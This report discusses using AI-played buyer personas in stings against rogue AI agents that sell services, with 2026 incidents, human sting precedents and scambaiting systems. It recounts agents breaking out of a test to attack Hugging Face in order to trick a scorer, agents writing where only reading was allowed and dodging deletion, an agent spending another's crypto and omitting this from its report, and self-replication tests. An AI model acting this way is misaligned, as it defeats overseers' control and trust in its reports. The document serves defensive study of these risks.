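# AI-generated buyer personas for sting operations against rogue AI sellers

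## Who would be stung, by whom, and why

In a sting, defenders pose as a party to a crime to identify, stop or deter those who would take part. Police have long run stings on people, often by posing as buyers. The stings discussed here would target AI agents that have escaped human control and sell services for money, and AI models would play the buyers. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act by itself over many steps. The worry is that a rogue agent might take work from someone who wants to kill a great many people. As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone running a sting of this kind, so the case that follows is imagined.

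An agent runs on a server that it rents in the name of a consultancy that does not exist. It sells research and computer break-ins, advertises on a criminal forum, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. The server and the AI model cost about $40 a day, and the agent stops running when its wallet is empty. One evening a man who gives his name as Anders asks it for a summary of some published papers. He pays $60 and seems pleased. Over the next two weeks he orders twice more and complains about a former employer. Then he explains that the work was for an attack meant to kill as many people as possible in one city. He offers $15,000, a third of it in advance, for more research and a way into a supplier's records.

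Anders is a fictional buyer run by a police force. An AI model writes his messages from a file that lists his age, grievances and spelling habits. If the agent turns the job down, the police learn that it refused on this occasion, and they can still pursue it for the break-ins. If it asks Anders to prove that he is real, the conversation continues. If it accepts and takes the $5,000, the police trace the payment to an exchange where the agent converts cryptocurrency into dollars to pay its rent. They send the conversation to the exchange, the hosting company and the email provider, and all three close the agent's accounts. By the next morning the agent has no server and no money it can reach, and nobody goes to court. But the agent may have had a copy with a second wallet on a server in another country, in which case the advertisement is back on the forum within the week under a different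 name.

The agent in this story is a *rogue AI agent*, an AI system that acts outside any person's or company's control and obtains its own money and computing power. It is also a *seller* because it offers services for payment; a person in the same trade is a human seller. Anders is a *persona*, an invented identity with a history and a manner of speaking, that an AI model plays. He claims to be a *mass-casualty client*, a person or group seeking help to kill large numbers of people. His approach to this one seller is a *decoy*, and one persona can be used for many decoys.

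### What a sting can do when there is nobody to arrest

An ordinary sting ends in an arrest, which removes the offender from the trade, brings the evidence before a court and deters others in the trade. Software cannot be arrested or tried, and the people around it are poor substitutes. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the model's developer, the infrastructure provider, the company that deployed the agent and the end user as parties who might be liable for damage, with no clear rule for choosing among them. The list is shorter for a truly rogue seller, because whoever launched it no longer controls it.

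Defenders cannot know in advance whether a forum account belongs to software or to a person. Some accounts will belong to people, who can be arrested. An operation aimed at AI sellers would probably catch some human sellers too, which may be its most solid result. When the seller is software, the remaining aims are to identify it, disrupt it and deter others.

Where investigators would look for a human seller's name, they look for the things an AI seller depends on: the wallets that receive its money, the company whose servers it uses, the model it runs, and its email and forum accounts. A decoy that pays is a good way to find the wallets, because the money has to be sent to one. The conversation also shows whether the seller would take mass-casualty work at all, which investigators can't learn by watching the forum. Many sellers might agree to steal passwords but refuse that. It is less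 clear what counts as one seller. *Personality self replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that small text files, on the order of 50 kilobytes, define the agents that people build with frameworks such as OpenClaw. Such a file can be copied almost instantly, and each copy can open its own wallet.

Disruption relies on the same list. An exchange can freeze funds that pass through it, but not coins in a wallet to which only the agent holds the key. Cutting off the agent's hosting is more effective. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that an agent has nobody to turn it off if it pays for its own hardware or runs on hardware whose owner has not noticed it. A hosting company can still turn the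 agent off if somebody tells the company what it is hosting, for example by sending a transcript from a sting. Identity checks on new customers also help. In 2025 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. The models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is weak evidence of how well the checks would stop them now.

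Losing accounts can hurt an AI seller even when no defender caused the loss. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, reports that the agent spent $30 a day on computing and earned $50 in 79 days. All five of its sales channels failed within the first 40 days, some because the platforms suspended it or its access key stopped working. The post is a weak source, and the agent it describes was on an allowance, but the order of events is believable. A seller that depends on its reputation on a forum would have more to lose.

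Deterrence is the least certain of the aims. A human seller fears prison, but an AI seller would have to be deterred by the expected loss from taking mass-casualty work, which exceeds the expected gain once a large enough fraction of the apparent clients for that work are decoys (the *decoy share*, or q). The seller must also suspect that stings are going on, act so as to stay in business, and have other work to turn to. Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require defenders to catch many sellers, but it does require sellers to weigh risks roughly as defenders imagine, and nobody has been able to observe such a seller.

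### What exists as of December 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a rogue seller. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the year's incidents by kind and concludes that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. However, a number of existing agents each have some of a rogue seller's properties.

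The idea is older than the incidents. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents outside human control earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned the idea into a dated scenario in which about 100,000 rogue agents are at large by November 2026. Seventy percent of them only earn money, mostly for the people who launched them, and somebody opens a dark-web marketplace where customers can hire them. Another 3% have destructive goals and seek out terrorist groups. November 2026 has passed without any public sign of such a population. The scenario's guess about motives is still useful, because the sellers it describes are mostly indifferent to their clients' purposes, and a sting targets such sellers.

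The best-known real case began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited a flaw in an internal software server in July 2026, reached the internet, and used credentials they found there to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production machines. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the break-in. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and the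 main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it.

So these agents were pursuing tasks set by people, by means that nobody had approved, as were the agents on a German wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed series of questions to look up and were allowed to read the internet but not write on it. They found a way to write anyway and pooled their answers. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting in ZZZ. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later described the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system acted against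 its developers' intentions.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how a research model that needed cryptocurrency for an assigned task searched for wallets with publicly known recovery phrases, spent from one that was not its own, and left this out of its final report. The coins came from a test network and had no value. OpenAI discovered the June 26 incident on September 25.

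Some experts object to calling these agents "rogue." Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the test environments were badly secured. A sting would serve no purpose against an agent chasing a test score, because it has nothing to sell and no wallet to freeze, and the company that runs it can end the run. The Hugging Face case is still relevant to deterrence because the agents shared warnings. Wijk and colleagues report that agents sometimes warned newcomers away from information they believed would get them disqualified. But those agents had a common interest, while rival sellers might be happy to let a competitor walk into a sting.

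The agents on iLands come closer to a seller's economics. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents price their own services, hire one another and work for human customers. Thinking, writing and using tools all cost tokens, the platform's currency, and an agent with none left goes dormant. The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave figures in a statement reposted by the writer Ernie Smith (2026). A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of about 230 a day, so a newcomer that earns nothing lasts between two and six weeks. At the time of the statement, in September, 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how long a seller with savings could keep operating after its income was frozen.

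When money seemed short in September, a wave of these agents emailed strangers for work, some of them pleading. KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026) traces the wave to what looks like faulty code that made them misjudge their balances. Dagens PS (2026), a Swedish business site, mentions one that offered a local newspaper 700 words for $75 and noted in its log that it had five days of resources left. None of them is a rogue AI agent. PawLogic runs the platform, limits transfers and, by Tang's account, pays for much of the computing itself. People create the agents, though the agents then choose much of their own work. Their emails show that an agent whose running depends on income will look for customers without anyone telling it whom to ask. These accounts don't cover whether a shortage of money would make an agent less choosy about a client's purposes.

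The remaining requirement is computing power that no company can withdraw. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published experiments on whether AI models could spread from device to device, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. A very large one, GLM-5.2, ran elsewhere and spread a much smaller model, rather than a copy of itself, across all eight machines of a test network in four trials out of five. The researchers had deliberately left those machines open. The models that could do the whole job were too big for the cheap devices they might hijack, and the models small enough for those devices could not finish it reliably. Anthropic stresses, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да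 се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, that fully autonomous self-replicating AI does not yet exist.

The gap is closing. Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. In another study, covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models on a self-replication test rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In these experiments too, people assigned the models the task of replicating. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post.

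Hijacked devices look like a poor source of computing for a rogue AI seller. Anthropic estimates, as Tom's Hardware reports, that a fleet on the scale of a botnet that infected two million devices would supply about as much computing as 40 high-end AI chips. A seller with paying customers can rent servers instead, which helps defenders because the hosting company can cut it off. If a seller did run on hijacked devices, a sting could still identify the wallets it used, but defenders would have no hosting company to contact.

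### Why the buyers would be AI models too

An undercover officer could play Anders instead of an AI model, and officers have posed as buyers of explosives and other weapons in many human stings. But undercover officers are few and slow to train, and each can manage only a few personas at a time, whereas AI sellers could be numerous and operate around the clock. Agent populations can also grow quickly. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents on iLands by October 23, less than three months after the launch. If one officer can run ten approaches at once and each takes two weeks, that officer can make 260 approaches a year, so approaching every agent in a population of that size once would take about 300 officers a full year. An AI model can play thousands of personas in parallel and answer at any hour.

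The calculation depends on an assumed number of sellers, and none is on record. If the first rogue sellers appear one or two at a time, a few experienced officers would work better than a thousand personas, because each conversation would matter and a clumsy one might teach the seller to recognize decoys. Being available around the clock is also less useful than it seems. A real mass-casualty client would usually be a person who sleeps, so a seller would have no reason to distrust a customer who answers in the morning. Automation is worthwhile when sellers are numerous or easy to copy, or when the aim is deterrence, which depends on the share of apparent clients who are fake.

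Police are the obvious candidates to run the personas, but an intelligence service, a hosting company or an AI company looking for misuse of its own models might each have reason to try. In 2026 outsiders did much of the detection. A small research group uncovered the agents on the German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's apparent decision not to disclose the episode raised new questions about how it had handled the Hugging Face breach. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes Swarmchasers, a loose group most of whose members met at a hackathon. They traced a fleet of agents on the servers of the Chinese company Tencent and made contact with them, and some of the agents wrote to a mailbox that the group had planted as bait. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models, so they too were working on assigned questions, one of them about which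 entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Groups like this can move quickly and can read a public wiki without permission. But they cannot compel an exchange to freeze a wallet, and using an invented buyer who asks for help with mass murder requires much more care than planting a mailbox.

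## What human undercover buyers had to show to be believed

Anders, the fictional buyer, won the agent's trust with three small orders. Court records show that officers and informants who posed as violent buyers in real stings usually had to offer much more. The four operations described here all targeted human sellers. In three, the supposed buyer wanted weapons or nuclear material for a violent cause. In the fourth, the buyers wanted an illegal online service, which is closer to what an AI seller would sell.

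### Viktor Bout and the false guerrillas

By 2007 the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout was hard to approach. The United States and the United Nations had sanctioned him, and his associate Andrew Smulian believed that governments were monitoring all his communications. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) therefore used a paid informant whom both men already knew. According to the US Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Viktor Bout* (2008), the informant had known Smulian for several years and had flown with Bout in the 1990s. In November 2007 the informant emailed Smulian about a business proposition for Bout.

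In January the informant met Smulian on Curaçao and introduced two more paid informants as representatives of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army designated a terrorist organization by the US government. The two asked for surface-to-air missiles and other arms, and gave Smulian $5,000 in cash for his travel. Smulian then went to Moscow to report to Bout, who showed him photographs of senior FARC officers and asked him to pick out the two men. Neither was a FARC officer, but Bout carried on. He also estimated that the group had between 9,000 and 12,000 people left, and worked out how many tons of weapons it could use. According to The Moscow Times' *US Defends Smuggling Case Against Bout* (2011), prosecutors later said that he had researched the FARC online before agreeing to a meeting.

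Most of this was a check on the FARC, the real organization the informants claimed to belong to. Bout could learn from it that the FARC might place such an order, but very little about whether these two men were members. Michael Braun, a former chief of operations at the DEA, told the Center for Public Integrity that the FARC had always needed weapons, and its drug trade made it believable that it could pay for them.

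More meetings followed in Copenhagen and Bucharest. The informants insisted on seeing Bout in person before paying for the arms. Bout, who was having trouble getting a Romanian visa, told Smulian to "make sure that it is real." A go-between who expects to profit from a deal has reason to explain away its oddities, and by then Smulian was doing much of the persuading himself. He told Bout that one of the buyers came from the jungle and that their papers were not good enough for travel to Russia.

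In early March 2008 Bout flew to Bangkok, met the informants at a hotel and agreed, on a hidden recording, to supply arms for use against Americans in Colombia. Thai police arrested him there, about four months after the first email. Besides the three informants, the operation needed help from authorities in Thailand, Romania, Curaçao and Denmark, as listed in the US Department of Justice's *International Arms Dealer Viktor Bout Convicted in New York of Terrorism Crimes*. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In *United States v. Bout* (2013), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected his claim that the sting was outrageous government conduct.

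### Twenty meetings in Moldova

Bout checked the buyers' organization, while the nuclear smugglers Moldovan police targeted in stings between 2010 and 2015 focused more on the buyers' money. A small police team ran four stings with FBI help, and the Associated Press' *Nuclear smugglers sought terrorist buyers* reconstructs them from case files, wiretaps and interviews.

The police began with an informant, an aging businessman who mentioned to a fraud investigator, Constantin Malic, that contacts had offered him radioactive material over the years. Some months after the first sting, a smuggler named Teodor Chetrus telephoned the businessman. Chetrus had bomb-grade uranium to sell and wanted a Middle Eastern buyer. Because Chetrus had chosen the go-between himself, the police did not have to arrange an introduction. The businessman spoke for the supposed buyer through months of phone calls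 and visits to Chetrus's farmhouse.

Chetrus refused to discuss large quantities until the buyer had proved that he was not an undercover agent. His boss, whom the gang called the colonel, decided to sell a small sample first, reasoning that police would strike at the first handover and never reach the rest. Chetrus had his own rule, which he explained to the informant on a tapped line: "Intelligence services never let go of the money." In June 2011 the informant took him to a bank in Chisinau, the capital, where a safe deposit box held 320,000 euros. Chetrus counted the notes and checked them for marks with a special light. Then he fetched the sample, and the police arrested him as he handed it over. He had applied the wrong test, because clean notes in a box show that a buyer can get hold of money, and his rule was about whether the buyer would part with it.

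The colonel's reasoning proved much sounder. He stayed in Trans-Dniester, a breakaway region that Moldovan police could not enter, and lost one sample and two helpers, one of them his wife. Malic had expected his superiors to let the first sale go through so that the team could reach the main stock. He was furious when they did not. Chetrus served barely three years.

In 2014 Malic went undercover himself as the agent of a Middle Eastern buyer. He had little training and drank vodka before each meeting to steady his nerves. The FBI gave him a shirt with microphones woven into it and a white Mercedes to make him look like a gangster. The team paid $15,000 for a sample and arrested six people, but five others escaped.

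The last operation took the most persuasion. Valentin Grossu, a middleman with radioactive material to sell, doubted that his client represented Islamic State, and an informant needed about 20 meetings to convince him. Here too the smugglers insisted that the buyer purchase a sample first. In February 2015, roughly eight months after the first contact, police arrested Grossu and two others, but the supplier disappeared with any remaining material. The Arms Control Association's *Smugglers Arrested in Moldova* (2015) reports that a State Department spokesman confirmed the operation.

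The buyer's violent purpose helped attract these smugglers. Chetrus ranted about Americans and wanted the uranium to go to people who would use it against them. Grossu's bosses wanted their goods to reach Islamic State. Bout told the informants posing as guerrillas that he and they had the same enemy. An AI seller that is indifferent to its clients' purposes would not have this reason to want the story to be true. For that seller, a plan for mass murder only adds risk, and a client who volunteers one is odd. The informants had to state their purpose aloud because prosecutors meant to charge Bout with conspiring to kill Americans. An AI seller will face no trial, but a persona still has to disclose the plan to learn whether the seller would accept, and it needs a believable reason for doing so.

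### The broker and the Iranian general

The longest of these operations dealt with that problem by keeping the violent client in the background. US prosecutors describe Takeshi Ebisawa, who is Japanese, as a leader of the Yakuza, Japan's organized crime syndicates. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Takeshi Ebisawa* (2022) describes how a paid informant, who had served time in prison for smuggling marijuana, met him in Tokyo in June 2019 and later introduced him to a DEA agent posing as a drug and weapons trafficker. The three met in Bangkok in September and in Bali in November. The agent's cover made him useful to Ebisawa, who knew armed groups in Myanmar that wanted weapons and could pay with drugs.

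Ebisawa brought up nuclear material first. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Nuclear Materials Trafficking Charges Against Japanese Yakuza Leader*, from early 2020 he told the agent that he had a large quantity to sell, and he sent photographs. After he asked repeatedly, the agent agreed to help him sell it to an associate posing as an Iranian general. In an August 2020 exchange that Time quotes from the indictment, the agent said on the general's behalf that Iran wanted the material for nuclear weapons, and Ebisawa later offered something more powerful.

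The general was therefore believable largely because the agent had already made himself believable through other business. In February 2021 the agent and two Danish undercover officers showed Ebisawa a warehouse in Copenhagen, where he handled rocket launchers and machine guns. That June and September an informant paid about $27,000 for two drug samples and a courier. In November the DEA sent $100,000 of supposed drug profits through bank accounts that an associate of Ebisawa controlled. Ebisawa delivered the equivalent of about $85,000 to another informant at a Tokyo train station and kept the rest as his commission. Unlike the buyer in Chetrus's deal, this one handed over money, and the deals cost the DEA about $42,000, not counting salaries, flights or the weapons on show.

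The COVID-19 pandemic kept the agent out of Thailand for much of this time. When he told the drug supplier this, the supplier urged him to come quickly. The delay had a plain excuse and did no visible harm to his cover. In February 2022, one of Ebisawa's associates showed him nuclear samples in a hotel room in Thailand, and a US laboratory later confirmed that they contained weapons-grade plutonium. Agents arrested Ebisawa in New York that April, nearly three years after the first meeting. He pleaded guilty and received a 20-year sentence in March 2026. The IRS's *Foreign national sentenced to 20 years in prison for conspiring to traffic* (2026) credits seven DEA offices and the police of four countries with helping.

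An AI persona could use the same arrangement and play a broker instead of the killer. A broker has an ordinary reason to buy several unrelated things, can plausibly know little about the plan, and mentions the purpose only as something his customer told him. But the arrangement worked on Ebisawa after more than a year of dealings, and Ebisawa had asked for a buyer, whereas Anders has to raise the subject himself.

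### A cryptocurrency company that the FBI invented

In all three cases the buyers met dealers or their go-betweens face to face. The closest precedent for buying an illicit service online is an FBI operation against market makers, firms that companies pay to trade their cryptocurrency tokens. Some sold *wash trading*, in which a trader buys from itself to make a token look popular so that outsiders pay more for it.

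The investigation grew out of a tip from the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a company called Saitama, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto Firms Charged With Market Manipulation in US Sting* (2024). The FBI created a company, NexFundAI, with a website and a working token, and people posing as its promoters looked for firms to help them. On a video call in March 2024, employees of one firm, ZM Quant, offered to push up a token's price and described using several wallets so that the trades would not look fake. That July and August, an employee of another firm, CLS Global, explained its trading algorithm over several video calls and sent a written proposal. "We've been doing that for many clients," he said, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. CLS's traders then began trading the token.

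The US Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* announced the results in October 2024. Prosecutors charged 18 people and companies, including three firms that had offered or supplied wash trading for NexFundAI. Authorities seized more than $25 million and shut down trading bots that served about 60 cryptocurrencies. CLS later pleaded guilty, and a court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from the US market. The IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* describes further indictments from another such operation, for which the FBI made several tokens.

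The prosecutors' statements mention no personal introduction and no test of the customers' identity. These firms advertised to strangers, and a customer's main credential was a token that needed trading. An AI persona could set up a website and a token with little help, but the people behind the cover still had to appear on video calls. The FBI's affidavit against the founder of Gotbit, another of the accused firms, also draws on confidential human sources as well as undercover agents.

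NexFundAI asked for a service these firms sold every week. Its success is good evidence that a persona could place routine orders like Anders's first ones, such as a summary of papers or perhaps a break-in, but poor evidence about his final request. A firm that has manipulated prices for many clients has no reason to find one more strange, but an AI seller may never have had a real mass-casualty client to compare Anders with.

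### Which of these things an AI could supply

The table sets out what the human buyers needed and how much of it an AI persona could provide. The last column is conjecture.

| Requirement | How human buyers met it | What an AI could supply alone | What needs human help | What an AI seller might not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducer | Informants with real pasts in the trade (Bout, Ebisawa); a businessman whom smugglers contacted themselves (Moldova) | A record of small orders and forum posts | Old accounts, or a known customer who will vouch for the persona | A personal introduction, if it already sells to strangers |
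| Money | $5,000 for travel (Bout); 320,000 euros on view (Moldova); about $42,000 spent (Ebisawa) | Haggling, and payments from a wallet that it controls | The funds, and permission to lose them | Cash to count or inspect |
| Physical presence | Hotels, a nightclub, a warehouse of weapons, a Mercedes | Text, and probably voice and video | Anything that somebody must hand over or show in person | Almost all of it |
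| Patience | Four months (Bout), about 20 meetings (Grossu), nearly three years (Ebisawa) | All the waiting and writing | Approval to continue | A long acquaintance, if it needs income soon |
| Knowledge | The FARC's needs, market prices, code words | Anything public, and the habits of the trade | Facts that only insiders know, and a check that the persona gives away nothing dangerous | Shared politics or a common enemy |

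Physical presence was the largest part of what human buyers had to show, and it is the easiest to drop. Some of it helped persuade the dealer, as when Ebisawa flew to Copenhagen to see the weapons. But much of it served the police, who needed to record the dealer in person in a country that would arrest him. The informants, not Bout, insisted on meeting in person. An AI seller has no body to arrest and could not attend a meeting, so defenders lose little by staying online. It might still ask for proof from the physical world, and a persona would then need a person's help to provide it.

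Knowledge seems to be an AI's strong point. A language model can pick up code words within a conversation, such as Smulian's "farming equipment" or Ebisawa's "bamboo" for arms. It can also prepare for questions like Bout's about the size and needs of a well-known group. A lone client such as Anders has no famous organization behind him. The seller therefore has less to check, but the client has no ready explanation of why he wants the work or where his $15,000 came from.

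The need for introducers is the main obstacle to running personas by the thousand. The violent stings all began with somebody whose past was genuine, and a computer cannot create a person the seller already knows. Police who catch a real customer of a rogue seller could ask him to vouch for a persona or lend it his account. That would give them a handful of credible buyers, but if one customer vouched for a thousand, the seller would have good reason to distrust them all. Mass approaches would therefore have to come from apparent strangers. NexFundAI's promoters approached the market makers that way, but nobody reached Bout or Ebisawa without an introduction.

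Money and patience are harder to judge. An AI persona can wait indefinitely at almost no cost, but somebody has to authorize each payment, and an AI seller could easily adopt Chetrus's rule. An agent that spends $40 a day on rent would spend nearly $10,000 over Grossu's eight months of doubt, so a seller short of money might accept a client after far fewer exchanges. A seller with a steady income could demand more, because 200 rounds of questions would take it little effort, whereas each of Grossu's 20 meetings required two people to travel and take a risk. The human cases don't show which kind of seller would be more common.

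### The stings that failed

Published cases probably overstate how often undercover buyers are believed, because police announce arrests but seldom announce that an arms dealer stopped answering an informant's calls. The Center for Public Integrity counted at least four DEA stings in six years that used fake FARC buyers, and all four ended in arrest. A DEA spokesman could not say how many others there had been, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 100% if the agency made only those four attempts, but 10% if it made 40 and the rest failed.

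The sellers in these cases may also be easier to fool than most. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Nuclear Materials In The Ebisawa Indictment* (2024) says that in the nuclear smuggling cases known to its writer, the small sample was supposed to come from a larger stock that did not exist. A seller who is bluffing about his goods is poorly placed to be strict about his buyers. Ebisawa's lawyer said that his client led no sophisticated syndicate. Others on the periphery of these cases were more careful. In the last three Moldovan stings, police arrested 11 people, and at least eight others got away. Those who escaped did not necessarily see through the buyer, but some of them, like the colonel, had arranged matters so that they could avoid arrest even if they misjudged him.

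Carelessness does not explain every case. Bout was experienced and under sanctions, yet he fell for a story that had caught another arms dealer, Monzer al-Kassar, the year before, and that involved one of the same informants. Braun had worried about using it again. In 2010, after Bout's arrest had become public, two more men agreed to sell to false FARC buyers. Three of the smugglers in Malic's 2014 case had already been in custody after earlier stings. These are also only the successes on record, but they make it hard to argue that only beginners believe undercover buyers, or that one well-publicized sting ruins the method. People in these trades seem to learn slowly from one another's arrests. AI sellers might learn faster, since a copy can be given the full transcript of the conversation that got the original caught.

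So the cases show what was enough to convince particular people, and the tests those people applied are evidence of what a wary dealer asks for. The cases can't show which tests ended other approaches. An operation with AI personas could keep better records than the police have published, because it could log every approach before making it, including those that a seller ignores. Silence would still be hard to interpret, because a seller that never replies to Anders may have seen through him, objected to the job, or run out of money the day before.

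## How an AI buyer persona is built and how well such personas work

Nobody has published an account of an AI model playing a buyer like Anders. The closest working systems do *scambaiting*, which means posing as a victim to waste fraudsters' time and obtain their account details. Several teams have tried such systems on real fraudsters. A group at the University of California, San Diego, built the best documented one, CHATTERBOX, to study frauds that take weeks to unfold. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes each of its parts, including those that did not work as intended in trials. CHATTERBOX is a good guide to keeping an invented person consistent for weeks, but it is little help with approaching a seller because it waits for fraudsters to write first.

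### The parts of a working persona

One pilot conversation ran for 28 days. A stranger on the social network Truth Social praised the posts of Jason, a fictional 53-year-old software engineer, and claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician. After five days and a dozen messages, the stranger suggested moving to a private messaging app. On WhatsApp, the fraudster checked in every morning, sent photos and short videos, asked for a photo of Jason and received one, and used a magazine article to bring up Bitcoin. On day 12, the fraudster pitched a trading app that Jason would have to install from outside the official app store, which he never did. When the researchers broke off the conversation, the fraudster sent Jason a message expressing worry about him.

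A persona needs a past that stays the same from one day to the next. Each of CHATTERBOX's 37 fraud-victim personas has a fixed biography, which the software includes in the model's prompt for every message. The researchers chose common names and large American cities so that no persona would match a real person. GPT-4o then filled in family, schooling, jobs, finances, hobbies and favorite films. A fraud victim's biography has to include something a scammer could exploit, such as loneliness or mild money trouble. A buyer's biography would have to explain where his money comes from, how he found the seller and why he needs to hire anyone.

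A biography can't cover every question, so the model also gets rules of behavior. To be believable, the persona should be trusting, reveal things gradually, write short and slightly ungrammatical sentences, and decline to answer trivia questions. Other rules help it extract information. When a fraudster proposes another app, the persona waits until he has named several, then insists on WhatsApp and makes excuses for not using the rest. When he names a way to pay, the persona claims to have forgotten a password or deleted the app, and each failure leads him to offer another account. A buyer persona could use the same method, because a customer whose payment won't go through has an innocent reason to ask for a second wallet address.

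The model also needs to be given the current time. In trials, it wished people good morning in the evening and discussed weekend plans midweek. The researchers fixed this by stamping every message with the persona's local time. They also gave the persona working hours and mealtimes, and instructed the model to apologize after a silence of more than eight hours. They labeled each message with the platform's name because the model had tried to send photos through channels where the software could not send them.

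A persona's memory has to carry over when a conversation moves to another service. CHATTERBOX had only eight WhatsApp accounts, because each one needs a phone number and a SIM card. The researchers gave several personas the same gender-neutral first name, such as Alex or Casey, so that they could share an account. If a fraudster was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp and asked another Alex to move there, the software halted the second conversation. A persona never gave out its own number. It asked for the fraudster's, wrote first and reminded him where they had met, so the software could match the new chat to the earlier conversation. AI buyers would face the same problem with wallets and forum accounts, since anything that several decoys share can link them.

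Software turns incoming photos, voice notes and the first frame of each video into text for the model. For outgoing photos, the researchers had an image model put an invented face on a real person's snapshot and then produce more pictures of the same face. Each persona has four photos. A person checked all of them for visible flaws and any resemblance to a real person.

Replies wait in a queue for a random time before they go out, because people do not answer instantly. People also approve replies in this queue. A staff member decides which new contacts to answer and picks a greeting from a short list. During development, a person approved the first ten exchanges with every fraudster. After that, the model could write by itself, with a compulsory check after every ten further messages from the fraudster. Sending photos or moving to WhatsApp always needed a person's consent. The researchers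 had tried letting models trigger such actions themselves, but the models sometimes did so even when the feature was switched off. This is a strong reason not to give the model control of payments when it plays a buyer.

### How fraudsters responded

The researchers ran CHATTERBOX for seven weeks in July and August 2025 and engaged 568 of the 4,725 fraudster accounts that made contact. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. Fraudsters asked to change platforms in 63% of conversations, and about a third of conversations moved to WhatsApp. When a cryptocurrency address appeared, it typically came after 74 messages. About 17% of conversations produced some lead, such as a link, an email address or a payment account, compared with 37% of those that reached WhatsApp. Fraudsters who agreed to move may have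 been more committed, so the move itself may not have caused the difference.

These figures measure how long fraudsters kept talking, not how many were convinced. Most conversations included some test of whether the persona was real. A fifth included a request for a selfie, and on WhatsApp the system met 84% of those requests. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report how many fraudsters saw through a persona, but they describe one mistake in detail. Nigerian fraudsters use the word "alaye" to recognize one another and avoid wasting time on a colleague. One who tried it on a persona received a reply asking what it meant. A real victim would not have known either, so the reply probably did little harm, but a customer on a criminal forum would stand out by asking the meaning of a word that everybody there uses.

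The largest set of results with a clear measure of success comes from a company's email system. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyzes five months of the system's conversations, in which ten invented victims wrote to addresses the company had linked to fraud. A version of ChatGPT drafted the messages. The aim was to get fraudsters to reveal the bank accounts they use to collect money, so that banks could close those accounts.

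The success rate depends on which conversations are counted. The personas began 2,638 conversations, and fraudsters answered in 1,285 of them (48.7%). About half of the silent addresses turned out to be dead already. Fraudsters disclosed an account in 466 conversations, or 17.7% of all those begun. Siadati and colleagues put the rate among answered conversations at about 32%, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. Their figure fits a denominator of 1,468, which is the total minus the 1,170 conversations they count as unanswered in another passage. Elsewhere they mention 509 successes among 1,599 conversations, and in one place only 33 successes. The 17.7% is the safest figure to use, and also the most useful for planning, since defenders spend resources on unanswered approaches too.

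A person reviewed every message before it was sent. For the first 120 days the reviewers sent the model's text unchanged. For the last 34 they could edit it, but left 69% of the messages as they were. The share of conversations that produced an account was almost the same without editing (17.8%) as with it (17.3%). Disclosures came sooner with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, though a 34-day period would also miss some of the slow ones. The results suggest that by 2025 a model could write most of a victim's emails without help, but the study did not test whether it could do so without supervision.

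### Why a fraudster is an easy audience

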